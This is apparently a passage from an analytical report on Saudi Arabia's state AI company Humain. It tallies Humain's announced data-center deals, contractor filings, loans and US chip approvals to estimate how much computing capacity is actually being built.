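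Photographs from the ground could show the cooling equipment more clearly than any satellite image, but few independent ones are likely to appear. CJR reports that Gulf governments have detained dozens of people over images of Iranian attacks, so residents have good reason not to photograph a possible target. Most pictures of the campus come from the people building it or from the state. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) used one from the UAE's official news agency. Such photographs can help an analyst identify the type of cooling, which Epoch AI still lists as unknown, but the developers choose what to show and when.

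## Humain's announced campuses in Saudi Arabia

Humain, Saudi Arabia's state AI company, has promised gigawatts of data centers, but the strongest evidence of anything running is one cluster of AMD chips that would need about 30 MW. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, launched the company in May 2025. The oil company Aramco bought 49% of it in November 2026, and PIF kept the rest.

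Even Humain's overall target is uncertain. Hancock (2026), in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*, reported in September that the company planned 1.9 GW of "AI computing capacity" by 2030 and over 6 GW by 2034. Two months later, Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) gave a goal of 3 GW of data center capacity by 2030. Humain may have raised its target, or the first figure may be IT power and the second total power. At a PUE of 1.4, 1.9 GW of IT power would need 2.7 GW in total, which would explain most of the difference. Either target is far above the 467 MW that all Saudi data centers, AI or otherwise, had in early 2026, according to official data.

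### The partner deals

| Date | Partner | Announced | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Amazon Web Services (AWS) | Cloud region costing $5.3 billion | Due in December 2026 |
| May 2025 | Nvidia | Up to 500 MW over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300 chips | Plan |
| November 2025 | Nvidia | Up to 600,000 chips in three years, in Saudi Arabia and the United States | Plan |
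| November 2025 | AMD and Cisco | Up to 1 GW by 2030, starting with 100 MW | Joint venture, first chips operating |
| November 2025 | xAI | 500 MW data center | Announced |
| November 2025 | AWS | Up to 150,000 AI chips in Riyadh | Announced |
| About September 1, 2026 | AMD and Cisco | Up to 250 MW more | Planned for the second half of 2027 |
| About September 1, 2026 | Together AI | 250 MW data center | Partnership |
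| September 2026 | DataVolt | 100 MW at Oxagon, on the Red Sea | Construction started |
| October 2026 | Nebius | Up to 50 MW at Oxagon | Preliminary framework |
| October 2026 | Nvidia | Up to 84 MW, about 27,000 chips | Partly subject to final agreements |

Amazon announced the AWS region 14 months before Humain existed. ServerNews includes the region in an account of Saudi Arabia's AI build-out and names Humain as one of the initiators, so a reader could easily credit Humain with the project.

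The three Nvidia figures are inconsistent. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) divides the latest, 84 MW, into 14 MW for about 6,000 B300s and 70 MW for about 21,000 next-generation Rubin chips, or 2.3 kW per B300 and 3.3 kW per Rubin chip. At those rates, 600,000 chips would need 1.4 to 2 GW, three or four times the 500 MW that Nvidia had announced six months earlier. Some of the 600,000 would go to the United States, and the wording, "GPUs or AI infrastructure technologies", could include other equipment. Humain did not say whether the 84 MW counts toward the earlier totals.

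Reports also differ on how firm a deal is. Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) makes the deal sound final. Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus* calls it a "preliminary framework agreement" for up to 50 MW, so Nebius could still take less or nothing.

### The AMD cluster

Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that a cluster of AMD's MI355X chips is serving customers. This is the only one of Humain's partner deals for which a supplier has publicly said chips are running. Middle East AI News adds that AMD's chief executive called it the company's largest cluster outside the United States for running AI models, and that Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, said 13,000 AMD chips would be deployed in 2026.

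AMD rates the MI355X at 1.4 kW. With the factor of 1.74 that Epoch AI uses for the rest of the equipment in servers not made by Nvidia, the cluster's IT power would be:

13,000 × 1.4 kW × 1.74 ≈ 32 MW

Each chip is worth about 2.5 H100e, so 13,000 chips would provide around 33,000 H100e. That is about the same as Epoch AI's estimate for Alibaba's Zhangbei campus, which has five times the power. But 13,000 was a forecast for the whole year, and fewer chips may have been running when the companies made their announcement. AMD and Humain also both benefit from reporting a large number.

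Evertiq gives the AMD cluster's location only as "in Saudi Arabia". It may not be in a Humain building, because the company also rents space. In June 2026 the listed contractor Al Moammar Information Systems (MIS) won an award to host Humain's equipment, worth more than 381.6 million riyals ($102 million), according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *"المعمر" توسع مشاريعها مع "هيوماين" بترسية تشكل 30% من إيراداتها* (2026). MIS did not expect to sign that contract until September 22, three weeks after the AMD announcement, so it is probably not hosting the AMD cluster.

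### Adding up the announcements

The table below adds up 11 capacity figures connected with Humain as if each were a separate project. The total may count some capacity more than once, because a data center's lender, builder, chip supplier and customer may each announce the center's full capacity.

| Group | Figures announced | Simple sum | After removing stated overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD and Cisco joint venture | 1,000 MW in total, 100 MW first phase, 100 MW for Luma AI, 250 MW next phase | 1,450 MW | 1,000 MW |
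| Oxagon | 1,500 MW campus, 360 MW first phase, 100 MW with DataVolt, 50 MW for Nebius | 2,010 MW | 1,500 MW |
| Other 250 MW figures | Loan framework, MIS building contract, Together AI | 750 MW | 750 MW |
| Total | | 4,210 MW | 3,250 MW |

The announcements show clear overlaps in the first two rows. Datamation's *AMD, Cisco, and HUMAIN Launch AI Joint Venture* (2025) reports that Luma AI, a video generation startup, contracted for all of the joint venture's first 100 MW. AMD describes the 250 MW as the next phase of the same venture. At Oxagon, Nebius would take half of the first 100 MW. TradeArabia's *HUMAIN, DataVolt to develop 100MW of NEOM AI Data Center* (2026) describes that 100 MW as part of a 360 MW data center, while MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) describes it as part of a 1.5 GW campus. Removing these overlaps reduces the total by 960 MW.

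The third row is harder to assess. In January 2026, a state lender and Humain signed a framework for financing 250 MW. In August, MIS's building contract grew to 250 MW. About a week later, Middle East AI News (2026) reported that Together AI, an American cloud company, would build a 250 MW data center with Humain. These could be the financing, construction and customer for the same buildings, which would reduce the total to 2,750 MW. AMD's 250 MW of chips could also go into those buildings, reducing it to 2,500 MW. Fierce Network's *HUMAIN taps AMD, Cisco and Together AI* calls the AMD and Together AI agreements "separate deals", but separate deals can involve the same buildings. And if the joint venture put all its capacity at Oxagon, the total would fall to 1,500 MW.

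The matching numbers are weak evidence that the deals share a site, because 250 MW is a natural size for a phase. Humain could settle this by naming the site for each deal. Until it does, the 11 figures could mean a total of anywhere from 1,500 to 3,250 MW, excluding xAI's 500 MW and the Nvidia plans. Only 350 MW, about a twelfth of the simple sum, has a builder, counting the MIS contract and the first 100 MW at Oxagon.

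### What the contractor's filings reveal

MIS's stock exchange filings are the best public record of Humain's construction. The contractor must disclose large awards, and it reports their value as a minimum percentage of its yearly revenue. Analysts have to convert these percentages into riyals using MIS's revenue, which was 1.272 billion riyals in 2025.

| Date | Disclosure | Minimum value | Time allowed |
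|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Award of a 50 MW data center | | |
| March 2026 | Contract for the 50 MW | 1.9 billion riyals | 12 months |
| August 2026 | Award raising the project to 250 MW | 8.8 billion riyals in total | Not stated |
| October 2026 | Work order 1, for 50 MW | 1.9 billion riyals | |
| October 2026 | Work orders 3 and 4 | 1.7 billion riyals each | 16 months each |

Work order 1 almost certainly covers the original 50 MW rather than an additional 50 MW. Akhbaar 24's *"إم آي إس" تستلم أمر العمل الأول من "هيوماين" بقدرة 50 ميغاواط* reports a value for the order nearly the same as that of the March contract, with a financial effect that began in the second quarter. The March contract also first affected MIS's accounts that quarter, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *"إم آي إس" ترفع عقد "هيوماين" فوق 8.8 مليار* (2026).

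Subtracting the values of orders 1, 3 and 4 from the total leaves about 3.45 billion riyals, enough for two more orders of 1.7 billion each. The project therefore looks like five orders of 50 MW each. If order 2 exists, as the numbering implies, Humain had ordered about 200 of the 250 MW by mid-October.

MIS's price is about $9.3 million per megawatt, three times the price in China Mobile's Horinger contract but not far below Epoch AI's standard figure of $12 million. That is realistic for complete buildings with power and cooling, but it would be far too low if the contract included AI chips. A second company, Edarat, has a $52.7 million contract to design and supervise the 200 MW expansion, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026).

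These records are much stronger evidence than a partner's press release, because a listed company that invented a contract worth seven times its yearly revenue would be in serious trouble. But they don't show what has been built. MIS said in August that the first phase was on schedule, but that is a contractor's description of its own work. Its quarterly accounts may be more useful, because builders normally record revenue as they complete the work. A large jump in MIS's revenue would suggest progress, although buying expensive equipment early could have the same effect.

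Al-Eqtisadiah's account of the August filing doesn't give the data centers' locations. Without them, an analyst can't use satellite or aerial images to check the contractor's progress.

### Named sites

Oxagon, the industrial zone of the new city of NEOM, is the easiest place to start looking. MEED reported on September 1, 2026, that work on the first 100 MW had begun. A week later, Martin (2026) wrote in *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM* that DataVolt wanted to build its $1 billion data center there faster. If the $1 billion is for the first 100 MW, the cost per megawatt is close to MIS's. Nebius's capacity would arrive in stages from the fourth quarter of 2027, so an image from late 2026 should show at most groundwork, foundations or perhaps the start of a frame. An analyst would need to distinguish the site from other construction in Oxagon, including a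 large hydrogen plant.

The other named site is Al-Saad, in Riyadh. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) reported on October 16 that Humain was seeking a main contractor for 100 MW there, with an option to expand to 200 MW. The estimated cost is $1 billion. The data center itself was therefore very unlikely to be under construction, though another firm might already have cleared the land.

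Ten days earlier, MEED's *Joint venture wins Riyadh data centre construction deal* (2026) named the Egyptian contractor Hassan Allam and India's Sterling & Wilson as winners of a Humain contract in Riyadh, apparently worth about $200 million. At $10 million per megawatt, that would pay for only about 20 MW.

A much larger campus is at an earlier stage. MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026) reports that Humain has chosen an infrastructure contractor on an "early contractor involvement" basis, in which a builder helps with the design before the client commits to full construction. The 6 GW is close to Humain's national target for 2034. Humain may plan to meet most of that target with this campus, so adding the two figures could count the same capacity twice.

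No one has published a series of dated images of any of these sites like the one used to test Khazna's claims in Ajman. Construction news is therefore the only independent evidence of what stands there in late 2026, and the 100 MW site at Oxagon is the only named one where building has reportedly started.

### Loans for chips and for the grid

In November 2026 the National Infrastructure Fund (Infra), a state lender, agreed to lend Humain up to 2.5 billion riyals ($667 million). Nexithon Technologies reports that up to $293 million of the loan is for chips with about 25 MW of IT load, and up to $373 million is for substations, power lines and grid connections that could support 1 GW of IT capacity.

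The chip loan is the more informative of the two, because 25 MW is a specific and believable amount. The loan comes to $11.7 million per megawatt. Epoch AI's standard rates for Stargate UAE imply about $26 million per megawatt for everything except construction and land, so the loan would probably cover less than half the cost of the equipment. Neither Infra nor Humain has said how much Humain has drawn, so the loan ceiling doesn't show how much equipment it has bought.

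Recording the grid loan as 1 GW of data centers would be a mistake, because it funds connections that future data centers might use. At $0.37 million per megawatt, it may not cover all of those connections. A contract for a particular substation would be strong evidence that Humain was serious about the site, because substations take a long time to build and are hard to use for anything else if they stand in an empty desert. The loan is the closest available substitute for an American interconnection request, although a request would also give the place and date.

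Infra's lending rules require customers for at least half of a project's capacity, but customers still in "advanced negotiation" count. A preliminary framework like Nebius's might be enough. A loan therefore does not prove that anyone has agreed to pay for the computing.

### Chip approvals

Humain's US authorization for 35,000 GB300s covers about 6% of the 600,000 chips the company announced the same month. Hancock reports that the limit still matters for Humain because Saudi Arabia lacks the export status that exempted G42.

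The authorization covers what Humain plans to install first. An MI355X is about as fast as a B300, so 13,000 AMD chips and 6,000 B300s would use up 19,000 of the 35,000. Each Rubin chip has more than three times the 8-bit speed of a B300, so if the department measures equivalence by speed, the 21,000 chips in the Rubin phase would count as about 71,000 B300s and bring the total to about 90,000. That exceeds the limit even if each GB300 counts as two chips, so Humain would probably need another license before the Rubin phase could open in mid-2027. It may already have one that neither side has published.

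Mohammed Soliman, an analyst at the advisory firm McLarty Associates, told Hancock that Humain was bringing in outside investors partly to prepare for an arrangement like G42's. Aramco's purchase does little to help with that, because the Saudi state controls Aramco. An American shareholder would be a better sign that the limit on chips was about to rise.

### How the dates have held

Humain's venture with AMD started operating in 2026, as the partners had said in November 2025 that it would. But AMD (2025) had described the first phase as 100 MW with MI450 chips, and the cluster that opened is smaller and uses the older MI355X. The next phase will use chips from the MI400 series, which includes the MI450, and should start to come online in the second half of 2027. The capacity that Luma AI contracted for therefore appears to be running late, unless Luma agreed to use the older chips.

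The Nvidia supercomputer is more doubtful. Nvidia announced the 18,000 GB300s in May 2025. In October 2026, Humain was planning to begin deploying chips of that generation in the fourth quarter, starting with a batch of only 6,000. If those are the first GB300-class chips Humain has received, a third of the original order was arriving 17 months after the announcement. Humain has not explained how the two plans are related, so the older one may be proceeding separately.

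The next good test is MIS's first 50 MW. Twelve months from the March 2026 contract is March 2027, and installing servers would take another three months, until June. Humain also aims to have 50 MW of Rubin chips ready for an unnamed American customer in June 2027, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026), as relayed by EconoTimes. The sizes and dates match closely enough that MIS may be building the halls for those chips, but neither company has said so. If the building is late, the customer's date would probably slip too.

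Work orders 3 and 4 run until about February 2028, so MIS is unlikely to finish all 250 MW before then. To reach 3 GW by the end of 2030, Humain would have to add about 740 MW a year, and the 350 MW that has a builder is less than half of one year's addition.

Humain would publish audited accounts, and probably a list of its main properties, as part of the stock market listing that Amin hopes to complete by 2029. For now, the most useful missing information is the location of the MIS project. An analyst who knew it could buy one sharp satellite image in March 2027, count the cooling units and see whether the first 50 MW has been built.
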